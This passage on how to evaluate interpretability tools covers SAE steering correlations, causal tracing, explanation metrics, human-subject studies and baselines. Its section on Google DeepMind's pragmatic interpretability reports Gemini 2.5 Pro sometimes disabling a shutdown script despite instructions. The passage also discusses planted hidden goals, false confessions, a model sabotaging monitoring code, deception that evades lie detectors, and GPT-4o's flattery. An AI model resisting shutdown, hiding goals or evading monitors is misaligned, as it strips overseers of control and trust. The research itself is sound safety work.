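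The October 2025 preprint by Wang and colleagues gives different intervals for the same groups. It reports a "95% CI" of −0.37 to 0.37 for the correlation of 0.54, which lies outside that range. Wang and colleagues got the range by repeatedly shuffling the steering scores and recalculating the correlation, so it covers the values to expect by chance if the two scores are unrelated. It shows that 0.54 is unlikely to be luck, but not how large the true correlation might be. The table uses the actual confidence intervals from the final version, presented at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2026. These come from a bootstrap, in which researchers repeatedly draw a new sample from the SAEs they have, with repeats allowed, and recalculate the correlation.

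### Selecting the latents that steer

Many latents have little effect on a model's output, however easy they are to describe. Wang and colleagues suspected that these had weakened the correlation, so they looked for latents that change the model's next-token prediction. They defined the change as

ΔC = −log p′ − (−log p),

where p is the probability of the most likely next token before they amplify a latent, and p′ is the probability of the most likely one afterwards. If amplifying a latent raises this probability from 0.5 to 0.8, ΔC is about −0.47. Latents with large positive or negative values are candidates for steering.

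Selecting latents roughly doubled the steering scores, to between 0.29 and 0.40. Wang and colleagues tried several subsets of latents for each SAE and kept the best, which may have inflated the gain a little. The overall correlation between interpretability and steering scores fell to 0.08 (interval −0.06 to 0.22), which means that the more interpretable SAE steers better in only 54% of pairs.

Wang and colleagues' evidence doesn't support their suggestion that interpretability may be detrimental for the best steering latents. The interval includes zero, and the interpretability score describes the SAE as a whole, not the latents they selected, so a readable latent could still be a better choice than an unreadable one from the same SAE. The preprint's slightly negative correlation, −0.07, is even weaker evidence because it used the percentage gain from selection instead of the steering score.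 SAEs that already steer well before selection have less room for a large percentage gain, and they tended to be more readable.

The steering test also depends on the descriptions. If a latent for desserts has the description "cake", the second language model will check for cake and give a lower score to an answer about ice cream. A bad description therefore lowers both the interpretability score and the steering score, which should make a positive correlation more likely, but the correlation was still weak. It also doesn't show whether any of the SAEs steers better than a plain prompt. AxBench, the benchmark that supplied the steering test, makes that comparison.

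### Locating a fact and editing it

An earlier study had found a similar gap for a different tool. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested causal tracing, which is meant to find the layers of a language model that store a fact. In causal tracing, a researcher adds random noise to the subject of a prompt so that the model can no longer complete it. With "The Space Needle is in the city of", the noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. The researcher then copies the original activations from a few neighbouring layers back into the noisy run and measures how much of the lost probability returns:

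tracing effect = (p_restored − p_noisy) / (p_original − p_noisy).

Developers had used the average results of tracing to decide which layers to edit to change a model's answer. Hase and colleagues tested this practice on 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. For each fact, they edited one layer at a time with the ROME method and measured how much the probability of the new answer rose, as a share of the largest possible rise.

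The correlation between the tracing effect and editing success was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

These two percentages exaggerate the contrast. ROME's average success was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. The 94.7% probably reflects mostly the failures at the last layer. But Hase and colleagues also tested other editing methods, and other goals such as erasing or strengthening a fact. In these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average. That left more for tracing to explain, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

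Causal tracing shows where a model carries a fact while it processes a prompt, but an editor needs to know where a change can override that fact. ROME worked well at layers 4 to 9 even for facts that tracing placed in earlier or later layers. Hase and colleagues don't conclude from this that tracing is wrong. Their experiments used short English prompts and fairly small models, so the result might differ with other prompts or models. Still, anyone who wants to use a localization score to choose where to edit has to test it on editing.

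### Explanations that predict a model's output

Correlation studies can also compare methods that explain ordinary statistical models. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, used 13 datasets of the kind that fits in a spreadsheet, such as chemical measurements of wines with quality ratings. They trained four types of model on each and explained them with four common methods, PDP, ALE, SHAP and LIME. Each explanation gives the effect of every input feature on the prediction, as a curve. Selbæk and Hammer read the effects off the curves and added them up:

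g(x) = a + c₁(x₁) + c₂(x₂) + … + c_p(x_p),

where c_j is the curve for feature j and a is a constant. A good explanation should make g(x) close to the model's own prediction on new data. They then checked whether five established scores predict this result. Infidelity and faithfulness correlation change the input and compare the change in the model's output with the one the explanation implies. Max-sensitivity measures how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Complexity and sparseness measure how far the explanation concentrates on a few features.

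Selbæk and Hammer calculated each Spearman correlation in two ways: across all results pooled together, and among the four methods applied to the same model and data. They also deliberately damaged explanations by adding noise to the curves or shuffling their values, and counted how often each score ranked the intact version higher.

| Score | Correlation, pooled | Correlation, same model and data | Intact explanation ranked higher |
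|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.63 | 0.45 | 98% |
| Infidelity | 0.12 | 0.43 | 74% |
| Max-sensitivity | −0.24 | 0.04 | 96% |
| Sparseness | 0.19 | 0.01 | 35% |
| Complexity | −0.09 | 0.00 | 32% |

Infidelity was about as good as faithfulness correlation for choosing an explanation method for a particular model. It seems almost useless in the pooled figures, but these mix differences between methods with differences between datasets, which don't matter for that choice. Max-sensitivity nearly always detected a damaged explanation, yet it could not predict which of four intact explanations would reproduce the model best. So a score can pass a test with known answers and still fail a correlation study. Complexity and sparseness failed both, and usually ranked the damaged explanation higher.

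The outcome here is still measured automatically. Selbæk and Hammer acknowledge that an explanation spreading its information over 40 features could do well without helping a person.

Research on circuits has a similar outcome. A circuit is a small part of a language model that researchers believe carries out one behavior, such as choosing the right name to complete a sentence. They usually score a circuit by its faithfulness, which they measure by replacing the signals from the rest of the model, often with activations from another prompt, and checking how close the output stays to the original. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of circuits of equal size and measured how often each gave the same answer as the full model on new prompts. For circuits found by four automatic methods, the circuit that matched the full model less often had the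 higher faithfulness score 13% to 24% of the time. This error rate is high, given that the score and the outcome both compare the circuit's output with the full model's.

Geng and colleagues also reported how much worse the wrongly favored circuits were. For a name-prediction task, they made alternative circuits by swapping parts of a known circuit for other parts of the model. Faithfulness favored the worse circuit in 6.1% of pairs, and that circuit gave the full model's answer 2.75 percentage points less often on average, which a developer could accept. When they scored circuits for a task about comparing years, using zeros as the replacement signals, faithfulness favored the worse circuit in 53.4% of pairs. The average gap was 25.5 points, and a developer could not accept errors that large and frequent.

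### Sample size, range and outliers

The SAE studies are larger than most of the word-embedding ones, which had six, nine or 16 embeddings, though Rogers and colleagues had 60. If two scores are unrelated and there are no ties, Kendall's τ for n independent versions of a tool will fall within about

±1.96 × √(2(2n + 5) / (9n(n − 1)))

of zero 95% of the time. This is ±0.52 for nine versions, ±0.38 for 15, ±0.25 for 30 and ±0.14 for 90. (The value for 15 is almost exactly the range in the Wang preprint.) A true correlation of 0.3 would be hard to tell from chance with fewer than about 22 versions, and even with 22 a study would miss it about half the time.

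However, versions of a tool are rarely independent. Selbæk and Hammer used 20 random splits of each dataset, but because the splits share most of their data, they averaged the results and counted each dataset once in their main tests. Similarly, Wang and colleagues' 90 SAEs are not 90 independent cases, because they come from only three language models. Their interval indicates what to expect from more SAEs for those models, but results for a fourth model could differ by more than the interval suggests.

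Wang and colleagues varied three settings, whereas Chiu and colleagues varied only the window size, so a steady trend along one setting is less likely to produce the whole correlation that Wang and colleagues found. But all 90 of their SAEs had dictionaries of about 16,000 latents and came from one middle layer of each model, and SAEBench suggests that dictionary size matters. They also used only one task. The embedding studies found that a score could predict performance on one task but not another, so the figure of 0.298 should not be applied to uses such as finding a model's faults.

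The range of quality in the collection also affects the correlation. If all the versions are about equally good, their order depends largely on noise and the correlation will be low, as it may have been for ROME. A few very bad versions can raise it. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) showed this for automatic machine translation scores, which researchers judge by their correlation with human ratings. Across 22 English-to-German systems, a score called YiSi-2 had a Pearson correlation of 0.92 with the ratings. Without the two worst outliers, the correlation was −0.01, so YiSi-2 was useful for identifying very bad systems but not for ranking the others.

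Outliers can also hide a relationship. YiSi-2's correlation for Gujarati-to-English was −0.57 with all 11 systems and 0.82 after the removal of a single one. Mathur and colleagues therefore recommend calculating the correlation without outliers as well, using a rule based on medians, which extreme values hardly affect. For human ratings s, compute

MAD = 1.483 × median(|s − median(s)|)

z = (s − median(s)) / MAD

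and leave out any system with z above 2.5 or below −2.5. The rule uses only the human ratings, because a system with a good rating and a bad automatic score is an error by the automatic score, and the correlation should include it.

The same rule excludes random projection from the six embeddings in Schnabel and colleagues' study. Its sentiment score is 62.95, and the six scores have a median of 73.62 and a MAD of 2.64, so its z is −4.0. Without it, the Pearson correlation between the intrinsic average and sentiment analysis barely changes, from 0.93 to 0.94. Also excluding Hellinger PCA, the next worst, lowers the correlation to 0.73, but four embeddings are too few to support a firm conclusion.

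Rank correlations are less sensitive to a single extreme value than Pearson's correlation is, but a group of bad tools at the bottom of both rankings will still raise them. Plotting the scores against the results is the simplest way to check for both problems.

### When a weak correlation is good enough

A score that is easy to compute can reduce the number of tools that need a full test, even if it correlates only weakly with usefulness. Suppose a developer has 30 SAEs for one language model and has the resources to test only 15 of them on steering. In Wang and colleagues' study, the average correlation between interpretability and steering scores within a model was 0.33. If the two scores follow a joint normal distribution with that correlation, the best SAE for steering has about an 87% chance of being among the 15 with the highest interpretability scores, compared with a 50% chance of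 being among 15 chosen at random.

The score is much less suitable for the final choice. Under the same assumptions, the most interpretable SAE improves on a typical SAE by only about half as much, on average, as the best one does. If the developer plans to select latents for steering first, as Wang and colleagues recommend, the average correlation within a model is only 0.05. The chance of keeping the best SAE is then about 57%, so the screening is hardly worth doing.

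How strict the screening should be depends on whether it is worse to accept a false improvement or reject a real one. Mathur and colleagues considered two uses for BLEU, the most common translation score, which counts the word sequences that a translation shares with a human one. A conference that wants to accept only real improvements would need a very high threshold. Most papers reported gains of 1 to 2 points, and human raters confirmed such gains only about half the time. Even about a quarter of gains of 3 to 5 points were between systems of similar quality. A researcher who wants to keep every good idea would need a threshold so low that it excluded almost nothing.

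Screening is also risky for new kinds of tool. BLEU correlated poorly with human ratings in most years from 2006 to 2012, possibly because some good systems then used hand-written rules and tended to get low BLEU scores. A developer who kept only the three SAEBench designs, out of seven, with the best reconstruction would have discarded Matryoshka before testing it on anything else.

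## Testing explanations on the people who use them

Researchers can measure steering, fact editing and circuit quality without human subjects. But many interpretability tools are meant for people, and are useful only if they help those people make better decisions. Testing this takes time, so researchers often use a quicker measure. They ask people to rate an explanation, or they test whether people who have read it can predict the model's output, which Doshi-Velez and Kim would class as a human-grounded test. Several experiments have compared these measures with how well people perform a task.

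### Explanation utility and debugging utility

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, define two measures of what an explanation adds:

explanation utility = P(correct prediction | with explanation) − P(correct prediction | no explanation)

debugging utility = P(error fixed | with explanation) − P(error fixed | no explanation)

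P stands for probability, and the predictions are about what the model will do with new inputs. A negative value means people did worse with the explanation.

Suppose a company's engineers can predict 60% of a model's outputs and fix 35% of its errors without a tool. With tool A they predict 75% and fix 37%, and with tool B they predict 65% and fix 45%. Tool A has an explanation utility of 0.15 and a debugging utility of 0.02, while tool B has 0.05 and 0.10. If the company wants fewer errors, it should choose B, although A did better in the prediction test.

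Measuring such small differences takes a lot of data. With 40 attempted repairs per group, tool B's debugging utility would have a margin of error of about ±0.21. The company would need about 370 attempts per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that utility, or more if each engineer makes several attempts. This is probably one reason most studies use lay volunteers and short tasks.

### Ratings and real decisions

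*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared both of these easier measures with a real decision. Volunteers on Mechanical Turk looked at 24 photographs of meals. A simulated AI, which was right 75% of the time, judged whether the fat in each meal exceeded a given percentage. Example-based explanations showed four meals that the AI had classed as similar, and rule-based explanations listed the main ingredients it had recognized.

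In the first experiment, 183 people saw the true fat content and an explanation, and predicted what the AI would decide. The "proxy tasks" of the title are simplified exercises like this one. In the second experiment, 102 people made their own judgments about the meals. Of these, 65 saw the AI's recommendation with explanations of both kinds, 19 saw only the recommendation, and 18 had no help.

| | Example-based | Rule-based |
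|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI: share who preferred it | 62% | 38% |
| Predicting the AI: accuracy | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Judging the meal: share who preferred it | 37% | 63% |
| Judging the meal: accuracy when the AI was right | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Judging the meal: accuracy when the AI was wrong | 0.63 | 0.48 |

People's preference reversed when the task changed. In the real decision, they preferred and trusted the rule-based explanations, but corrected fewer of the AI's errors with them. Accuracy on the prediction test was no different between the two kinds, so neither that result nor the ratings from the real task would have shown a designer which kind was better for catching errors.

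Buçinca and colleagues suspect that people have to study the explanation to predict the AI's decision, but can skip it when judging a meal. When they asked 11 people to think aloud while judging meals, eight preferred the example-based explanations, as most people had in the prediction test. Talking about the explanations may have made them pay more attention, though 11 people are too few to be sure.

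The reversal is better evidence than the experiment's other main result, that explanations raised overall accuracy from 0.68 to 0.74. Only 19 people saw recommendations without explanations, and the significance test treated all 2,016 answers as independent, although each person gave 24. People with explanations also did no better than if they had accepted every recommendation, which would have given an accuracy of 0.75.

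Ratings were a poor guide in another experiment too. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) asked students to rate from 1 to 7 how well an explanation showed the reasons for a model's output, and then to predict the output for an altered input. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of raising a rating from 4 to 5 on the students' accuracy was −2.9 to 5.2 percentage points for film reviews and −2.6 to 5.3 for data on people's incomes. There could be a small relationship between ratings and accuracy, but not one that would help anyone choose between explanations.

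People may rate an explanation higher partly because it is longer. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) reports a Spearman correlation of 0.46 between people's ratings of an explanation and its word count. Explanations that were harder to read also got higher ratings. Longer explanations may contain more information, so the raters weren't necessarily wrong. But a developer who tuned a tool on such ratings would probably make its explanations longer and harder to read.

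### Predicting a model and correcting it

Hase and Bansal's main aim was to find out which explanations help people predict a model. They tested 32 students, some of them twice, and collected 2,166 predictions about two models. One classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The students made predictions before and after seeing explanations from one of five methods:

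- LIME lists the words or facts that most influenced an output, with a weight for each.
- Anchor gives a rule that nearly always leads to the same output.
- Prototype shows the most similar known example.
- Decision Boundary shows a few changes that would reverse the output.
- Composite combines the other four.

Hase and Bansal analysed each method by type of data and again by type of test, which makes 20 overlapping comparisons. Only two showed a significant gain. LIME raised accuracy on the income data by 11.3 percentage points (±8.8), and Prototype raised accuracy on altered inputs by 9.5 points (±8.6). Even if no method had any effect, we would expect one significant result in 20 by chance, so these gains need confirmation. Students gave Composite some of the highest ratings, but it produced no clear gain.

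An explanation of one output can leave out what people need to predict another. In one case, the model had classed a review of "a bittersweet film" as positive, and Anchor gave the word "bittersweet" as the reason. The students then had to predict the output for a version that replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed other words. Anchor's rule didn't help them because it covered only reviews that contain "bittersweet".

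People who can predict a model well may still use it poorly. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment, and people saw either its full formula or only its predictions. The two-fact and eight-fact versions gave matching predictions for nearly every apartment, so any difference in people's estimates came from how the researchers presented the model.

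People who saw the two-fact formula were best at predicting the model's output. But on ordinary apartments, they followed the model's predictions no more closely than people who saw only the eight-fact model's predictions. Following the model more closely would have made them more accurate.

The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its estimate was far too high. In the first experiment, people who could see the formula, which showed the reason for the error, corrected the estimate less than people who couldn't. The second experiment had the same result with prices cut to a tenth. In the third, people wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model, and the difference disappeared. It returned in the fourth experiment, except among people who saw a warning that the apartment was unusual.

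Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the formula distracted people from the odd number of bathrooms. The third and fourth experiments fit this explanation and suggest that it could help to ask people for their own estimate first or to flag unusual cases. All four experiments tested lay users on one simple type of model and a few strange apartments, so experts who work with a model every day might do better.

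### Explanations written by language models

The explanations in these experiments were mostly lists, examples and formulas. Language models can now explain an answer in fluent prose, but studies from 2026 suggest that such explanations often make people more confident without making them much better at predicting the model's behavior.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed 28 people GPT-4's answer to a yes/no question and asked them to predict its answer to a related question. When they also saw GPT-4's explanation of its answer, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. The change in accuracy ranged from −2 to +6 points, depending on how the researchers constructed the related questions.

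Hong and Roth also had language models make the predictions. The weaker of two models gained about 30 points from explanations, and the stronger about 15. A study without human subjects would therefore have greatly overestimated how much the explanations help people.

Explanations improve some decisions, but they can also raise people's confidence without making them more accurate. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 27 people visual patterns with a missing panel to work out. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when people saw the AI's answer, but their confidence did not rise. When they then saw an explanation, their confidence rose, but accuracy changed little, to 48.8%.

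In a further experiment, 80 people answered logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, with an AI that was right 60% of the time. People who saw only its answers got 48.5% right, and those who also saw a language model's explanations got 72.5%. These explanations also got higher ratings than the alternatives, so ratings and performance agreed here. A verbal argument may be easier to check against a logic question than against a visual pattern. Each group had only 20 people, but the difference is large.

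Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, chose problems that people could not check. They asked high school graduates to judge a language model's answers to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. There were five groups of 25 people, and each person judged four right answers and four wrong ones.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference | Explanations rated helpful |
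|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | – |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 72.4% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 64.0% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 56.5% |

People most often rated the one-sided argument as helpful, but the full reasoning, which had the lowest rating, was at least as good for telling right answers from wrong ones. Palod and colleagues conclude that only showing arguments both for and against an answer improved people's judgement. Their results don't support this, because people told right answers from wrong ones just as well with the full reasoning. With about 100 right and 100 wrong answers per group, two groups' scores on this would have to be about 19 points apart to rule out chance, and no two are.

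Developers can also train explanations directly to improve people's decisions. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), people tried to tell whether a person or an AI had written a text. They were right 63.8% of the time with explanations trained on real people's decisions, compared with 51.2% to 55.2% with five other kinds of explanation. One of those five was trained by the same method, but on decisions simulated by a language model. The language model was a poor substitute for real people, because with the untrained explanations it was right 76.4% of the time and they were right only about half the time.

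### What a fair control group needs

Measuring what an explanation adds requires a comparison group that gets everything except the explanation, including the model's outputs. People who see an AI's answer and an explanation may do better than people with no help just because they saw the answer. Buçinca and colleagues therefore included a group that saw recommendations but no explanations.

In a prediction test, the explanation must not reveal the model's output. LIME's explanations include the model's predicted probability, so anyone shown one for a test input could copy the answer. When Hase and Bansal tested predictions on new inputs, they explained one set of examples and tested people on another. They also chose inputs on which the model was right half the time, so that people couldn't succeed by assuming it was right. In a debugging test, the control group should be free to run the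 model on any input, as an engineer without the tool would be.

Both groups also need the same total time, including any time spent learning to use the tool. Hase and Bansal's students studied the same examples again when the explanations appeared, then repeated the same test, so some of their improvement may have come from practice. Another group could have done the same without explanations, to measure the effect of practice. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that persuasive explanations made decision times longer and more variable without improving average accuracy.

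An open-ended session can show how people use a tool, but not how much they would have found out without it. For *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, researchers met each participant for two hours and let them explore a text classifier with SAEfarer, a program that displays an SAE's latents.

Finally, researchers need to measure over-reliance, the tendency to accept an AI's answer when it is wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used a measure called weight of advice:

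weight of advice = |u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|,

where u₁ is a person's first estimate, m is the model's, and u₂ is the person's final estimate. Someone who moves from $1.0 million to $1.3 million after seeing a prediction of $1.4 million has a weight of 0.75. A high weight is good when the model is right and bad when it is wrong, so researchers should report the two cases separately.

Cohen and colleagues do this with two rates. Agreement, a, is how often people choose the AI's answer when it is right. Error recovery, r, is how often they find the right answer when the AI is wrong. If the AI is right in a share p of cases, people's accuracy is

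accuracy = p·a + (1 − p)·r.

In a second puzzle experiment, with 20 people per group, people shown language-model explanations had an agreement of 0.842 and an error recovery of 0.162. Those shown the AI's probability for each possible answer had an agreement of 0.758 and an error recovery of 0.375. The AI was right 60% of the time, so people's accuracy was 0.570 with explanations and 0.605 with probabilities. If agreement and error recovery stayed the same with an AI that was right 90% of the time, explanations would give the higher accuracy, 0.774 compared with 0.720. The measured differences were not statistically significant, but the calculation shows why a test should use an AI that makes errors about as often as the one people will work with.

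## Choosing the downstream task and the baseline

Buçinca and colleagues found that people preferred one kind of explanation when predicting an AI's decision and another when making the decision themselves. A result like this depends as much on the task as on the tool. So once we have checked a score and tested whether it predicts usefulness, the third step is to choose a task to test the tool on and a baseline for it to beat.

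### Google DeepMind's case for starting with a task

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had changed how it chooses and judges its research. The team had hoped to reverse-engineer neural networks, which means working out almost completely how they turn inputs into outputs. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains that progress had been disappointing. The team also wanted work that would pay off within about ten years, in time to help make artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can) go well.

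A project now starts with a real goal, which the team calls a North Star, such as finding hidden goals in powerful future systems. Those systems don't exist yet, so the team picks a proxy task that stands in for the North Star and uses today's models. For example, one group could train a hidden goal into a current model, and a second group that doesn't know the goal could try to find it. A proxy task is suitable only if success on it would make the researchers more confident of reaching the North Star.

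The researchers then try the simplest methods first, and turn to complex ones only if those fail. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro was given a series of math problems and warned that it would be shut down before it could finish. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. The team read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that two incompatible instructions had confused it. When the team changed the prompt to say that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied. A tool that reads activations could have added little here, so this task would be a poor test of one.

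Much of the team's argument comes from its work on SAEs in 2024. The team had hoped that SAEs would break any activation into readable parts, and it measured progress by the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity. It found designs with a better trade-off, but perfect reconstruction was unrealistic, and nobody could say how a somewhat smaller error would affect anything people might do with an SAE. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) recalled learning little in the first half of 2024.

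The team learned more once it gave SAEs tasks. It had predicted that a probe trained on a few latents would work better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe, but this was mostly wrong. SAEs also did poorly at removing information from models. But they helped researchers notice things they hadn't been looking for, such as latents that show whether a model can recall any facts about a person or place. The team concluded that SAEs are good for discovery, but that someone who already knows what to look for should collect examples of it and use a simpler method.

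Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) had drawn the same distinction six months earlier in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*, and argued that it cleanly separates the positive results about SAEs from the negative ones. At least one partial exception is a study, mentioned by Google DeepMind, in which SAEs seemed better for detecting personal information, a known concept, though not on English text alone. A developer who tested SAEs only on known concepts would probably reject them, but might keep them after testing them on discovery.

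This history is one team's recollection, and the team can't know what it would have learned from a different plan. But it is consistent with the SAEBench results, in which the designs that reconstructed best often didn't score best on other tests.

### Six properties of a good task

Evaluators need to know the right answer, and the easiest way to ensure this is to train it into the model themselves. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to play Taboo, a game in which a player gives hints about a secret word without saying it, and then tried to extract the word. They could score every attempt because they had chosen the word. Marks (2025), in *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects*, warns that a model under investigation may make a false confession, naming a secret it doesn't hold. Investigators who don't already know the secret may be unable to tell that the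 confession is false.

The answer should also matter to a decision about safety. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez et al., 2026) proposes judging interpretability research by whether it leads people to decisions they would not otherwise have made. Suppose a model puts a serious security hole into its company's monitoring code. The company should respond differently depending on whether the model was confused or acted deliberately, so a tool that could tell the two apart would be valuable. In contrast, nobody could act on the discovery imagined in *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability* (Marks, 2025), that a rounding error makes one model's vector for "tough luck" 1.00001 times too long, with no noticeable effect on the model's behavior.

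An interpretability tool has little room to help on a task that simple methods can already do. Standard machine learning improves a model's behavior using examples and judgments of how well the model behaved. Marks argues that if people can easily trigger and recognize a fault, such as flattery, they can train it away, and an interpretability tool is unlikely to do better. A tool is more likely to help when ordinary training is difficult. For example, if all the X-rays that show pneumonia come from one hospital and all the healthy ones from another, a classifier can learn to recognize the hospital instead of the disease. Moving patients between hospitals to get better data may be impractical, so a way to find and remove the classifier's dependence on the hospital would be useful.

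The embedding studies showed that results on one task may not apply to another, and the same is true of interpretability tools. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which researchers found an SAE feature for refusing requests in chat-formatted text, but the feature did not carry over to ordinary web text. A set of tasks should therefore vary the model, the kind of text and the fault.

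Many tasks don't resemble the cases people care about. Orgad and colleagues note that much research uses small models and looks at a single next token, while models in real use write long answers. Planted behaviors can be unrealistic too. In one hidden-goal exercise, the researchers had a dataset that included some of the obviously suspicious documents used to train the model, so some solutions amounted to sophisticated text search. A real case might offer no such clue. But real cases seldom come with a known answer, so it makes sense to measure how often a tool succeeds on planted faults, then check on a few real cases that the tool that did best is still the best.

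The task also has to be quick enough to repeat. Google DeepMind's team aims to find out within two weeks whether a line of research is working. An experiment that needs hundreds of attempted repairs per group would take much longer, so a developer might use an automated task while building a tool and save the experiment with people for the end.

### The baseline rule

A tool can succeed at a good task and still be unnecessary if a method that doesn't use interpretability does just as well. Marks therefore wants researchers to show that their methods beat such alternatives in what he calls a "fair fight". Orgad and colleagues call the common practice of comparing interpretability methods only with each other "grading on a curve". The embedding studies had the same problem, since a plain bag of words beat all six embeddings at sentiment analysis.

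The rule guards against two mistakes. The first is believing an insight that isn't real. Saliency maps, for example, are meant to highlight the parts of an image that influenced a classifier, but they can look just as convincing when the classifier has random weights. The second is finding something true but unimportant. A tool that solves a practical problem better than the alternatives is less likely to lead to either mistake.

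Marks's own research shows how hard it is to find the strongest baseline. He and his colleagues wanted to train a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies without relying on gender, even though every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse a woman. Using their method, SHIFT, they identified the parts of the model that seemed to represent gender and switched them off. They compared SHIFT with the only reasonable baseline they could think of. Marks later learned of a much simpler baseline that does about as well, which is to delete the gendered words from the biographies before training a classifier. Deleting words would fail on many similar problems, but SHIFT might fail on them too. Until someone finds a task where SHIFT works and deletion doesn't, the experiment is weak evidence that looking inside the model was necessary.

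Language models can help developers find baselines they would not have thought of. *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (2026) describes using them to write simple competitors to deep learning methods, and defines a measure of how well these do:

simple baseline strength = (simple baseline's score − trivial score) / (new method's score − trivial score).

The trivial score is what a predictor gets with almost no effort, for instance by always giving the most common answer. If the trivial score is 50%, the simple baseline scores 74% and the new method scores 80%, the strength is 0.8, so only a fifth of the gain over the trivial score required the new method. On the tasks in the paper, the automatic baselines recovered much of the reported gains, mostly on the first attempt. These were prediction tasks, not tests of interpretability tools, but the same calculation applies to both.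 It gave 87% for the SAE with fixed random directions in Korznikov and colleagues' probing test.

For a fair comparison, the baseline should get the same data and effort as the tool. If a tool uses a model's activations and a set of sample answers to make the model more honest, Marks would compare it with telling the model to be honest, putting the sample answers in the prompt, and fine-tuning the model (training it further) on those answers. If the developers tried 20 settings of the tool, whoever writes the prompts should also get 20 attempts, and both should be scored on answers that neither has seen.

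Computing cost is harder to equalize. Potts (2026), in *Methodological disaster zone*, estimates what it would cost to train the SAEs in Gemma Scope, a large public collection. Training them took about 6.3 × 10²² operations, a fifth of what the language model GPT-3 required. A chip that does 10¹⁴ useful operations per second would need 175,000 hours, which would cost $210,000 to $350,000 at $1.20 to $2.00 an hour. Potts calculates that it can be cheaper to train thousands or even millions of tiny classifiers than one large SAE. But anyone who downloads existing SAEs pays almost none of this, so evaluators should report both the full cost and the extra cost for someone who already has the SAEs.

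A tool that reads a model's activations should be compared with two baselines. One is a probe, which also reads activations, so the comparison shows whether this particular tool is needed. The other is a black-box method, which uses only inputs and outputs and so shows whether looking inside the model is worthwhile. The black-box comparison matters to outside auditors because companies often keep their models' internals private.

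Even a fair comparison may not reflect what people would do in practice. A company that wanted to sort biographies could collect or generate some about male nurses and female professors, and Marks has no doubt that this would beat SHIFT. He considers a restricted comparison good enough to validate a research finding, but someone deciding whether to adopt a tool should also compare it with all their other options.

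### Objections to judging tools by tasks

Researchers who work on a proxy task for long enough may get better at the task without getting closer to the goal. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less informative once people aim at it. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that reacts only when a model writes something like "I should lie now". Such a detector could do very well on a benchmark but miss a model that deceives people more carefully. The team's remedy is to keep looking for ways the task and the goal could diverge, and to change the task when they do.

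The remedy doesn't include a way to notice the divergence, and Barez and colleagues list the fidelity of proxies among the field's open problems. A partial solution is to keep a second task for the same goal and never tune anything on it, as Faruqui and colleagues suggested for similarity benchmarks. If results improve on the first task but not on the second, the first is probably no longer a good measure of progress toward the goal.

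Another objection is that basic science can't name its uses in advance. A commenter on the Google DeepMind post asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict how their theories would change the world before they had thought of them. Interpretability has also had unplanned successes. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, lists several discoveries that improved AI models. For instance, the discovery of induction heads, parts of a language model that can continue a pattern from earlier in the text, led to better designs for a rival type of network.

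Potts counts almost any careful analysis of a network as interpretability, so his list supports analysis in general more than it supports tools like SAEs. The examples are also about improving models' performance. On safety, Potts conceded in August 2025 that there was still no success story. When GPT-4o became extremely flattering earlier that year, people detected the problem from its behavior, and its developers fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody traced it to any part of the network. Anthropic's steering against evaluation awareness later in 2025 may be the kind of success that was missing.

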